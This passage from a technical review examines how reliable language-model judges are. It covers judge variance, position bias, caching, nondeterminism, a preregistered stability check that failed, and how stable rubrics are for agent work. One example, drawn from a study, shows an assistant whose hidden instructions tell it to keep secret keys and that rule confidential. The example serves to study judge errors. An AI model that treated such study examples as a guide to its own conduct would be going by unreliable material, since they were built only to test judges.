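The improvements may still be real. The MDDs come from the nine-judge panel with the general rubric, so they are somewhat higher than they would be in a careful evaluation. With MT-Bench's own instructions, the MDD for 30 tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.56. The formula also assumes two unrelated systems from the study, while many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge that gives the original high scores for its style will probably do the same for the modified version, so some of the system-by-judge error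 cancels.

One of Anand's checks compared separate sets of answers from the same system, and the usual test found a significant difference only 2.5% of the time. This suggests that random noise rarely causes false alarms, but the check can't detect a judge's preference for one system over another because it involved only one system.

A gain of 0.28 points may therefore be real according to the judge that measured it, but adding more tasks with the same judge can't show whether other judges would also find it.

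### Asking which answer is better

So far the judges have scored one answer at a time, which is called *pointwise* scoring. In *pairwise* scoring, a judge sees two answers and picks the better one, which removes disagreement caused by some judges spreading their scores more widely than others. For example, suppose one pointwise judge gives two systems averages of 4.5 and 4.0, and another gives them 4.0 and 2.0. Both prefer the first system, but the formula counts the difference between the gaps, 0.5 and 2 points, as system-by-judge variance.

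Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline model, GPT-4o mini, on 24 tasks. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order. With the orders averaged, the single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Without the oldest models, it was still 0.954 or 0.974, depending on the order. The pairwise experiment used fewer judges than the main study and different systems, so the change of question may not explain all of the rise, but the rise is large.

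The main drawback of pairwise comparison was that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. The median of 53 published improvements in win rate was 7.0 points, so always showing the new system first could produce a typical improvement from position alone. Averaging the results from both orders removes the overall advantage. Order also affects pointwise scoring. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges favor score options at particular positions in a rubric's list.

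A ceiling of 0.986 also doesn't mean that one judge is enough to detect small gains. With both orders averaged, the MDD for one judge was 19.1 percentage points at 30 tasks and 9.8 at the 805 tasks in AlpacaEval 2. Almost all of the 9.8 points comes from relying on one judge, because the reported system-by-judge variance, 0.0011, implies an MDD of $1.96\sqrt{2\times0.0011}$, or about 9.2 points, even with unlimited tasks. Anand instead attributes the large MDD to the difficulty of measuring a small effect on a yes-or-no outcome with a few hundred tasks. The coefficient is still high because the systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and disagreement of several points is small compared with that spread. The variance estimate is rough, since it rests on four judges, but using two judges would clearly help more than adding another thousand tasks.

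Individual pairwise verdicts can also be unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two judges each compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority for that question. When the judges scored the answers separately on a 10-point scale, the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Many of these pairs were nearly tied, and a single verdict doesn't show how close the decision was.

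### When repeated judgments are copies

In Anand's first attempt to measure the residual, the service that passed requests to the judges was *caching* replies, meaning it stored each one and returned the copy when the same request came again. As a result, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were identical to the last character, and the residual variance appeared to be zero. The copies were detectable because the study had logged an identifier for every reply.

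A stability check with caching switched on gives a perfect result because the judge scores each answer only once and repeats return the stored score. That score still contains noise, but the formula assigns it to the system-by-task-by-judge term, as if it were the judge's lasting opinion of that answer. Readers would wrongly conclude that the judge is perfectly consistent and that repeating its calls is pointless.

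Software can easily prevent the error by treating each repetition as a new request. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, keeps a separate cache for each repetition by default. Partial caching is harder to notice because some verdicts still change. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reran judges without blocking caching, so it describes its measured rates of changed verdicts as lower bounds.

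### Rerunning a judge and replacing it

Ayyagari's study used the same three benchmarks but seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the choice of tasks matters more than noise from the judge. Four judges evaluated ten models, and each judge repeated every judgment ten times at temperature 0. When the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated a judgment on Arena-Hard, any two of its verdicts differed 4.9% of the time on average. These differences mostly averaged out over 500 tasks, and the same models made the top three and the top five in all ten reruns.

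Ayyagari then counted how many of the nine pairs of neighbors on the leaderboard were too close to separate. On Arena-Hard, uncertainty from the choice of tasks left six pairs unresolved, and adding the main judge's rerun noise didn't change that number. Across all the judges and both pairwise benchmarks, rerun noise never added more than one unresolved pair.

The two studies measured different kinds of judge error. Rerunning one judge reveals the residual, which shrinks as tasks are added, but not the system-by-judge term, because the judge's preferences are the same in every run. Ayyagari had to change the judge to see that term. Of 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, 12 held in all ten reruns of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight of those held for every judge that tested them. In three of the remaining four, another judge usually preferred the other model. In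 the fourth, one rerun of one judge reversed the result.

One of the three compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself higher, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Gemini may have favored its own answers, but a length limit had also cut off some answers, and the judges may have treated those differently. Gemini's ranking was consistent across ten reruns, so rerunning it did not reveal the disagreement. The judges were comparing answers in pairs, so pairwise scoring doesn't remove disagreement among judges when the models are close.

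Using several judges doesn't have to cost more than using one. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating them, so that the first judge scores the first task, the second judge scores the second, and so on. The paper tests this on MT-Bench with five models that also serve as the judges. A single randomly chosen judge ranked a different model first than the whole panel did about half the time, whether it made 5 or 50 calls per task. With rotation, this happened 20% of the time at 5 calls per task and 0.2% of the time at 50.

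The variance figures from Anand's nine-judge study suggest a similar benefit. One judge scoring all 80 MT-Bench questions once would give a coefficient of about 0.54. Rotating five judges through the same questions would raise it to about 0.76 without extra calls. Having all five score every question would take five times as many calls and raise it only to about 0.81.

Zhu and colleagues treat the average of their five judges as the right answer, so using all five leaves no error from the choice of judges. Anand instead treats the judges as a sample from a larger group, so using five still leaves a fifth of the system-by-judge variance. Anand's approach suits a claim that a system is better according to language-model judges in general.

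### Errors that judges share

Adding judges averages out their disagreements but not the mistakes they have in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

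$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied a different panel of ten judges and found that they were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

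Preferences that all the judges share don't lower the generalizability coefficient. If every judge likes long answers, the coefficient can be high for the same reason that word count had a nearly perfect ICC in the first section. On the three public benchmarks, answer length explained 13 to 17% of the variance between systems.

Anand tested how much agreement with people improves as the coefficient rises, using SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had rated. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with three experts rose less, from 0.596 to 0.710, and stopped improving before the largest designs. In every design, only 23 to 32% of the experts' top three systems were also in the judges' top three, compared with 19% for a random choice.

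## A preregistered test that found its judge too unstable to use

Rerunning a judge changed little at the top of Ayyagari's leaderboards, because the noise in single verdicts mostly averaged out over hundreds of tasks. But Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, needed a judge whose individual readings would repeat. They wanted to study whether a model can predict from the first steps of a solution whether the final answer will be right. They *preregistered* their stability checks, writing down in advance what each check would measure and what result would count as a pass. The judge failed, so they never got to their research question.

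The tasks were arithmetic problems, each with one exact answer. One model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each problem. A second model, the judge, saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the steps of one solution and estimated the probability that the solution's answer was correct. The judge ran at temperature 0 on an online service that handles many customers' requests on the same machines.

### The two failed checks

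The first check repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session and compared how the judge ranked the four solutions each time. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation. For four solutions without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{10},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that solution $i$ moved. Swapping two neighbors gives 0.8. The required median was 0.90, so without ties at least half the groups had to repeat their order perfectly. The actual median was 0.400, which is the value when one solution moves two places and the two it passes each move one. Of the 31 groups in the analysis, 29 fell below 0.90. Yet the probabilities themselves had hardly moved. The median change was 0.0067, well within the preregistered limit of 0.03.

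For the second check, the judge ranked ten solutions in a single reply. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 such requests, waited at least 24 hours and sent the same requests again. The whole ranking had to match in 99% of cases, but it matched in only 78%.

In both checks, every request got a reply in the right format, and the service reported the same model name throughout.

### Labels that changed the ranking

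An earlier version of the first method had failed for a different reason. The judge answered A or B, one meaning "correct" and the other "incorrect", and Zhu and Zhang recorded the probability of each letter. Swapping the letters' meanings tended to reverse the ranking, with a median correlation of −0.63.

Suppose two solutions have the following readings on a log-odds scale, where 0 means an even chance of being correct and higher numbers mean a better chance.

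| Solution | A means "correct" | B means "correct" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

P leads with the first labeling and Q with the second because the judge's bias toward the letter A is +0.5 for P and −0.2 for Q. If the bias were the same for every solution, all the readings would shift together and the ranking would stay the same. The real judge's bias also depended on the solution, with a median of +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones.

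Averaging the two labelings cancels most of this bias. Zhu and Zhang adopted the average before the run that scored 0.400, so they needed another explanation for its failure.

### Solutions with almost the same score

Suppose the judge gives four solutions probabilities of 0.970, 0.971, 0.972 and 0.973, and then 0.972, 0.970, 0.973 and 0.971 when it repeats the measurement. No probability has moved by more than 0.002, but the rank correlation is zero.

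The real scores were often even closer. In a typical group, the smallest gap between neighboring solutions was about $3\times10^{-10}$, some twenty million times smaller than the typical change on repetition. Twelve of the 32 repeated groups contained exact ties. (The analysis dropped one of these 32 groups because its repeat scores were all equal, which leaves the correlation undefined.)

The tasks caused much of this. The model that wrote the solutions was right 78% of the time, and only 16% of tasks had both right and wrong solutions. In the rest, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so the judge had no correct order to find. Agreement was highest when the judge saw half the steps, with a median correlation of 0.77. It was zero at 25%, when the solutions had barely diverged, and zero again at 100%, when the judge could see the final answers and gave nearly the same score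 to solutions that were equally right or wrong.

More sampling would not have made the check pass, because averaging reduces noise but cannot separate tied solutions. Zhu and Zhang simulated a version that estimated each probability from up to 500 yes-or-no answers, which would have taken 748,000 calls. The median correlation reached only 0.57, and none of the 500 simulated studies passed.

### Identical requests with different replies

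The second check failed even though the requests were identical. A likely cause is rounding, which also makes coding agents vary at temperature 0. Other requests can change the order in which a server adds numbers, and this can change the rounded total. For example, if a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

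Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the software added numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests the server processed together, all 1,000 responses were identical.

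How stable the judge looks depends on what has to match. A ranking of ten is particularly fragile because one swap anywhere breaks the match. If each of the nine pairs of neighbors had an independent 3% chance of swapping, only about 76% of rankings ($0.97^9$) would repeat exactly. In the real replays, 11 of the 22 changed rankings differed by a single swap of neighbors.

| What has to match | Agreement in the 100 replays |
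|---|---|
| The whole ranking | 78% |
| The top solution | 95% |
| The order of each pair | 98.6% |

Zhu and Zhang could have called the judge nearly stable if they had been free to choose a metric after seeing these results. Preregistration ruled that out, but it doesn't make the chosen metric the right one. A study that uses only the top solution doesn't need the other nine to stay in order, and Zhu and Zhang recommend matching the metric to the conclusion it will support.

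### Waiting, changing provider and running a private server

Zhu and Zhang first suspected that the service had changed overnight. A fixed model name doesn't rule this out. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but updates to the surrounding software can cause "minor differences in observable behavior".

Researchers can detect such changes despite the noise. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services hourly for over four months, recording the probabilities of the first token of each reply. These probabilities vary between requests, but a lasting shift in their average suggests that the model or its software has changed. Chauvin and colleagues found nine likely changes across 14 services at one provider, Fireworks.

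The failed replay can be explained without an overnight change. Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement between whole rankings was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days. Over five more days, the medians were 81.5% and 81.0%. Agreement was lower on one of those days, at 78%, but nothing in the records distinguished that day in advance, so a tester could not have known to avoid it.

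Changing provider didn't solve the problem either. Median agreement within a day was 74% for a model from Mistral, 77.5% for Qwen, 85% for OpenAI and 88% for DeepSeek. Some services return a "fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the model's software setup. DeepSeek's stayed the same throughout, even though about one ranking in eight changed. OpenAI's took 19 values in one day, and rankings with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than rankings with different ones.

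A private server with the kind of software Thinking Machines describes did better, but only when it had no other traffic. Agreement was 98.7% then, and 89.3% with eight other streams of requests running. These figures exclude badly formatted replies. Counting those as disagreements lowers them to 92.8% and 83.0%. Zhu and Zhang tested only one model on one setup, but their result shows that turning on such software doesn't guarantee identical replies.

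### Errors of known size

The evidence about near-ties came from the judge's own scores, which might be close even when two solutions differed in quality. Zhu and Zhang therefore built sets of ten solutions, one correct and nine with a deliberate arithmetic error, so they knew the size of each error in advance. The judge ranked each of 85 such sets four times.

The judge could detect even small errors better than chance. It ranked the correct solution above an incorrect one in 76% of comparisons when the error was less than 0.1% of the right value, 81% when it was 1 to 10%, and 99% when it was 10 to 100%. Its accuracy fell to 90% for larger errors.

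The judge seemed better at detecting larger errors mostly because some types of error were easier to spot, and those types were more common at some sizes than others. Within four of the five types, larger errors were no easier to detect. For off-by-one errors that changed the value by at least 100%, the judge preferred the correct solution in only a third of 36 comparisons. This is weak evidence by itself, because the 36 were nine comparisons repeated four times.

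A slightly wrong answer to these problems is still wrong, so a good judge of correctness doesn't need to distinguish small errors from large ones. But a developer could not use this judge's rankings to tell which of two wrong solutions was closer to correct.

### How far the result applies to other judges

Zhu and Zhang logged 52,988 request attempts, but the two failures were measured on 31 groups of solutions and 100 replays. Those samples are large enough to show that the judge missed the thresholds. If the replays are independent, the 95% interval for the 78% agreement is about 69% to 85%, far below 99%. But the results are a poor guide to judges in general, because all the tasks were of one kind and, as Zhu and Zhang acknowledge, the design itself created a worst case. A judge that compares clearly different answers may be much steadier.

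Judges can repeat simpler verdicts consistently. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, mainly on choosing the better of two answers, with caching turned off for the repeat runs. Two judges had a reliability above 0.95 across repeat runs but still favored answers in one position. For one of them, Qwen 3 8B, the first answer's win rate was 19 percentage points from an even split.

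Ayyagari's results show how much judges differ in consistency on ordinary leaderboards. Two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, although caching may have hidden some of the noise. For most comparisons, the verdict never changed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on Arena-Hard, it changed in only one in eight comparisons over ten runs, but in those it differed between two runs about 40% of the time.

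Near-ties also affected rankings on these leaderboards. Two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2 swapped places in four of Gemini's ten runs. Yagubyan, who deliberately chose answers of similar quality, found that a majority vote needed 11 repetitions to agree with the 50-run majority 95% of the time. The extreme instability in Zhu and Zhang's study may be unusual, but people often use judges to choose between models that are nearly tied.

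### Choosing a threshold that a good judge can pass

Zhu and Zhang conclude that no judge of this kind could have met their thresholds, so failing them could not distinguish a good judge from a bad one. They had set both thresholds without measuring how much the readings normally vary. They recommend starting with a pilot to measure this variation and the typical gap between the items the judge has to rank. About 1,000 calls, or 2% of the number they made, would have been enough to expose the problem.

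The next step is to simulate the check with a good judge and a degraded one. Zhu and Zhang suggest that the good judge should pass at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%. Their original replay check, which required a judge to match on at least 99 of 100 replays, fails this test. A judge with a true agreement rate of 88%, the highest among the four providers, would pass about once in 24,000 attempts. Even a judge with a true rate of 99% would fail about a quarter of the time.

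Researchers should fix the threshold only then. If the pilot suggests that a good judge agrees with itself 88% of the time and the researchers would reject one at 70%, they could require at least 80 matches out of 100. The good judge would pass about 99% of the time and the 70% judge about 2%. The simulation can't show whether 88% is stable enough for the study, because that depends on how much noise the researchers can accept and still answer their question.

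If the study needs more stability, researchers can choose tasks with clearer differences, or exclude near-ties by a rule they set before seeing the main data. They can also combine several rankings into one, provided they fix the number in advance rather than repeating until the rankings agree. In Zhu and Zhang's simulation, two combined rankings were identical 94% of the time when each was built from three replies, and 98% with five. The simulation treats noise as swaps between neighbors in an underlying order, so it may overestimate agreement for solutions that the judge is equally likely to put in either order.

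## Rubrics for agents' work, tested by regrading, rewriting and verified results

Zhu and Zhang's judge had to rank nearly equal solutions, and tiny changes in its probabilities were enough to reorder them. Benchmarks of agents' work usually give the judge an easier job. Their rubrics list yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a report names the cause of an error, and the judge decides whether the output meets each one. These verdicts tend to stay the same when the output is regraded, but that doesn't show whether the criteria are the right ones. Rewriting the rubric from scratch and comparing its scores with results that can be verified without it are harder checks, but they come closer to showing this.

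### Grading the same output again

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents 284 software tasks in which agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests, or reorganize code without changing what it does. Experienced engineers wrote the rubrics. Three experts then reviewed every task, and the team dropped any criterion that at least two considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. To check whether the grading was stable, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers to codebase questions five times. The five gradings agreed on 506 of 510 criteria (99.2%).

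An answer to one of these questions passes only if it meets every criterion, so one changed verdict can turn a pass into a fail. But four split criteria can affect at most four of the 30 answers.

This result is about the grading, not the rubric, because the criteria stayed the same throughout. If the rubric for the sales task in the first section had no criterion for the corrected total, a report with the wrong total could get full marks all five times.

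Raghavendra and colleagues also compared different judges. Two graders will often agree by chance, particularly if both mark most criteria as met. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of criteria on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both mark 80% of criteria as met, chance alone produces agreement on 68%, so actual agreement on 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

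On 1,306 judgments, three judges from different companies agreed with one another at kappas of 0.74 to 0.84, while repeat gradings by Opus 4.5 agreed at 0.98. If about half the verdicts were positive, these kappas mean that two different judges disagreed on 8 to 13% of criteria and Opus 4.5 disagreed with itself on less than 1%. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to use one fixed version of the judge and to compare models only on grades from that version.

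Human graders checked 200 of the judgments. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 with Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 with GPT-5 and 0.88 with Opus 4.5, which became the benchmark's judge. The graders also used the written criteria, so this agreement shows that Opus 4.5 applies the criteria much as they do, but not that answers meeting the criteria are good.

The most repeatable way to run a judge may not be the most accurate. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade 400 *patches*, or proposed code changes, five times each. When the model answered without reasoning first, the five verdicts split on 4.8% of criteria. With moderate reasoning, they split on 6.9%, and the average scores of 107 patches moved by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gerek and colleagues kept the version without reasoning because its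 verdicts were more repeatable, but they note that this doesn't show which version is more accurate.

One of their cases involves an error that regrading would probably not reveal. The task was to change the default permissions for files uploaded through the Django web framework. Four patches made the same effective change to one setting and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Repeated gradings of the same patch differed little, with an average standard deviation of only 0.02.

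### How accurately judges apply the criteria

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires labels that don't come from the judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 criteria, each paired with a research report or the full record of a coding agent's work. Two groups of people independently decided whether each output met its criterion. They agreed on 90.4% of cases, and the team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

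The coding agents had met 698 of their 843 criteria, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to both possible answers:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met criteria marked as met}}{\text{all met criteria}}+\frac{\text{unmet criteria marked as unmet}}{\text{all unmet criteria}}\right).$$

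A judge that always answers yes scores 50%. The results below are averages over several categories of criteria, such as facts, numbers and tool use.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best of the 18 judges did about as well as the human annotators did before the team settled their disagreements. The remaining errors matter most on tasks where an output has to meet every criterion. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all ten criteria will pass about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). A score that adds up the criteria would fall by only 5% on average.

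Judges sometimes made errors by accepting partial evidence. In a simplified example from the paper, an assistant's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secret keys or to mention this rule. It refuses to reveal a key but cites the rule as its reason. The criterion is whether the assistant kept its instructions hidden, and the judge answers yes because the key stayed secret. Judges also made the opposite error of adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as a particular wording.

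Three of the strongest judges mostly made different mistakes. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. Independent errors would overlap less, but a second judge could still catch many of the first judge's errors.

Running the same judge repeatedly helps less. Most of the gain from a majority vote came within the first three to five votes. Peng and colleagues ran six judges repeatedly on coding records. Seed 2.0 Pro had the steadiest overall score, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, but ranked fourth in balanced accuracy, at 78.7%.

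How a developer calls the judge can matter more than the number of votes. When one call covered four or five criteria, all the tested judges became less accurate on coding records, often by 10 points or more. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. A prompt that improves one judge may also make another worse. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

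These figures apply to clear criteria. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because nobody could check them reliably, such as one that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. A developer who uses a rubric without removing such criteria should expect more errors.

### Writing the rubric again

Any rubric is one of many that someone could have written for the task. Gerek and colleagues measured how much the choice matters when a language model does the writing. In their method, an agent explores a software project as it stood before anyone had fixed a particular problem, and writes about ten criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A judge then reads the description of the problem and a patch, and decides which criteria the patch meets. The score is the weighted share:

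$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 otherwise. The method is meant for projects where tests are missing or hard to run. To find out whether it works, Gerek and colleagues applied it to SWE-bench Verified, where tests had already sorted patches from 15 systems into passing and failing.

They measured the separation with the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite its name, the AUROC has a simple meaning. Pick one passing and one failing patch at random, and it is the probability that the passing patch has the higher score, with ties counting as half. For $n_p$ passing patches with scores $x_i$ and $n_f$ failing patches with scores $y_j$,

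$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_p n_f}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[x_i>y_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i=y_j]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means that every passing patch outscores every failing one, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

Suppose two rubrics score the same five invented patches.

| Patch | Tests | First rubric | Second rubric |
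|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | Pass | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | Pass | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D | Fail | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| E | Fail | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Three passing patches (A, B and C) and two failing ones (D and E) make six pairs. With the first rubric, A outscores both D and E, B ties with D and outscores E, and C loses to D but outscores E. Counting the tie as half a win, the AUROC is $4.5/6=0.75$. The second rubric also has four wins, one tie and one loss, so its AUROC is the same. But A drops from first place to fourth, and E rises from last place to a tie for second, even though it fails the tests.

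The real patches gave a similar result. The agent independently wrote three rubrics for each of 100 tasks. On the 77 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, the mean AUROCs were 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818, differences that could be due to chance. But the scores from any two rubrics for the same patch differed by about 0.11 on average. Gerek and colleagues compared the effect of a new rubric with that of regrading on a sample of four patches per task.

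| | Same rubric, graded again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement on the order of the patches (Kendall's τ) | 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Tasks on which the whole order stayed the same | 63 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

The last row understates the difference, because it requires all five gradings to match in the first column but only two rubrics to match in the second.

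The mean AUROC held steady because it averages over many tasks. The new rubric separated the patches better than the old one on some tasks and worse on others, and per-task AUROCs correlated only 0.58 to 0.74 between rubrics. A developer can rely on the average to judge how well the method works overall, but choosing between two patches for the same task means relying on a single rubric.

Grading again with the same rubric doesn't remove this uncertainty. Writing a new rubric produced about 16 times as much variance in the score as regrading with the old one. Averaging each patch's score over three rubrics would reduce the standard deviation from 0.081 to about 0.047, just as adding judges can reduce uncertainty that adding tasks can't. Writing longer rubrics seems to help less. In an earlier trial on 44 tasks, rubrics with an average of 23 criteria had an AUROC of 0.754, and rubrics with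 ten had 0.751.

The same model wrote all three rubrics from the same instructions. If it tends to omit a requirement, all three are likely to lack it, so their agreement doesn't show that they are complete.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, found larger changes when they generated new rubrics for harder questions, which press for a definite answer although the supplied documents don't support one. A rubric failed if it scored an unsupported answer at least as high as an honest one. On 45 hard questions, averaging over several new rubrics per question lowered the failure rates of three rubric-writing models by 7.7, 14.5 and 15.8 percentage points, compared with the original rates from a single rubric per question.

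Much of that drop is probably due to selection. Qin and colleagues had chosen these questions because rubrics from at least two of three models had already failed on them, and two of the failure rates started above 95%, so new rubrics had little room to do worse. Results for individual questions show the instability more directly. One model wrote six rubrics for each question, and on 27 of the 45 questions some failed and others didn't. Some of this variation comes from the rest of the procedure, since repeating it with the same rubric changed 3 of 22 results. But a developer who generated only one rubric per question couldn't have known how often another would give the opposite result.

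### Comparing the scores with verified results

Gerek and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.826 across all 400 SWE-bench tasks with both passing and failing patches. Every passing patch outscored every failing one on 109 of these tasks, but on 35 the scores separated passing from failing patches no better than chance.

The scores separated passing from failing patches much less clearly for the strongest system. Its passing patches scored only 0.06 higher on average than its failing ones, compared with 0.48 for the weakest system. Gerek and colleagues see this partly as a merit, because the failures of stronger systems may come closer to solving the task. This has some support from the tests, where 29.8% of the strongest system's failures passed at least some of the tests that a fix had to pass, compared with 3.8% for the weakest. The judge may also give polished code high scores even when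 it fails. Either way, the scores are little help to a developer who wants to know which of a strong agent's patches will work, although the AUROC over all 15 systems looks good.

The fixes that the projects adopted averaged 0.814 and scored below 0.5 on 47 of the 500 tasks. Some of those low scores may be due to incomplete fixes or mistakes by the judge, but some criteria probably demanded things that the task didn't require. Among patches that passed the tests, those that resembled the adopted fix averaged 0.872 and those written differently averaged 0.777, which suggests that some criteria describe one particular solution.

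When a rubric and a test disagree, either can be wrong. One Django task was to fix a crash that occurred when a user entered an impossibly large year. Nine systems submitted patches that prevented the crash and met every rubric criterion, but all nine failed because the test required the exact output "0-0-0", which wasn't in the task description. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the rubric score was clearly wrong, since a patch scored 0.943 even though it contained a malformed line that stopped the code from loading.

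*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison in a field where most runs fail. Agents receive raw measurements of which genes are active in which parts of a tissue, and have to reach a specific scientific conclusion. In one task, the agent must find the patterns of gene activity that mark the parts of a lung tumor most closely related to its distant metastases. The agent chooses its answer from a fixed vocabulary, and a program checks it. A separate rubric gives credit for important steps in the analysis, such as tracing a metastasis to its origin through inherited genetic marks instead of similar gene activity.

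Four judges applied these rubrics to 792 trajectories. The scores of any two judges correlated at 0.91 or higher, and all four put the models in broadly the same order. But the rubric scores correlated at only 0.36 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.57) with how well the same model's attempts at the same task did on the verified answer. (Diks and colleagues call this last measure a pass rate, but it is above zero for more trajectories than the number of passes allows, so it probably includes partial credit.) Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most verified passes, with 8 in 72 runs, but its average rubric score was 46.5%, compared with about 63% for GPT-5.5, which also passed 8 runs.

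Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Only 47 of the 792 runs passed, and a rare outcome keeps correlations low. The correlation between a score and a yes-or-no outcome is

$$r=\frac{M_{\text{pass}}-M_{\text{fail}}}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $M_{\text{pass}}$ and $M_{\text{fail}}$ are the average scores of passing and failing runs, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores and $p$ is the share of runs that pass. Passing runs averaged 72.2% on the rubrics and failing runs 45.8%, a wide gap, but the correlation between rubric scores and passing was only 0.24. If half the runs had passed, with the same averages and the same spread within each group, the correlation would have been about 0.46. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common passes are, and it was 0.79. That is not far below the 0.826 for code patches, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because Diks and colleagues pooled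 runs from different tasks.

The ranking by verified results is also uncertain because there were so few passes. The 95% interval for 8 passes in 72 runs is 5.7% to 20.4%, which overlaps the intervals of models that passed only three times, so Gemini 3.5 Flash may have been somewhat lucky.

The rubrics also measure something other than whether the final answer is correct, so an agent that does most of the analysis well but picks the wrong conclusion gets a high rubric score and fails the verified check. When Diks and colleagues read 75 of the trajectories, they found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed most often in this way. A rubric that measures progress should give these runs credit, but its score should not be read as the chance that the conclusion is correct.

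Differences in progress may not fully explain the rubric scores. After adjusting for the task and the verified result, Diks and colleagues found that some models still scored up to 26.8 points lower than expected and others up to 11.6 points higher. They suggest that the trajectory's style and the judges' preferences may contribute. All four judges were models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also received the highest rubric scores. If the judges all favored ways of working like their own, that could have raised those scores.

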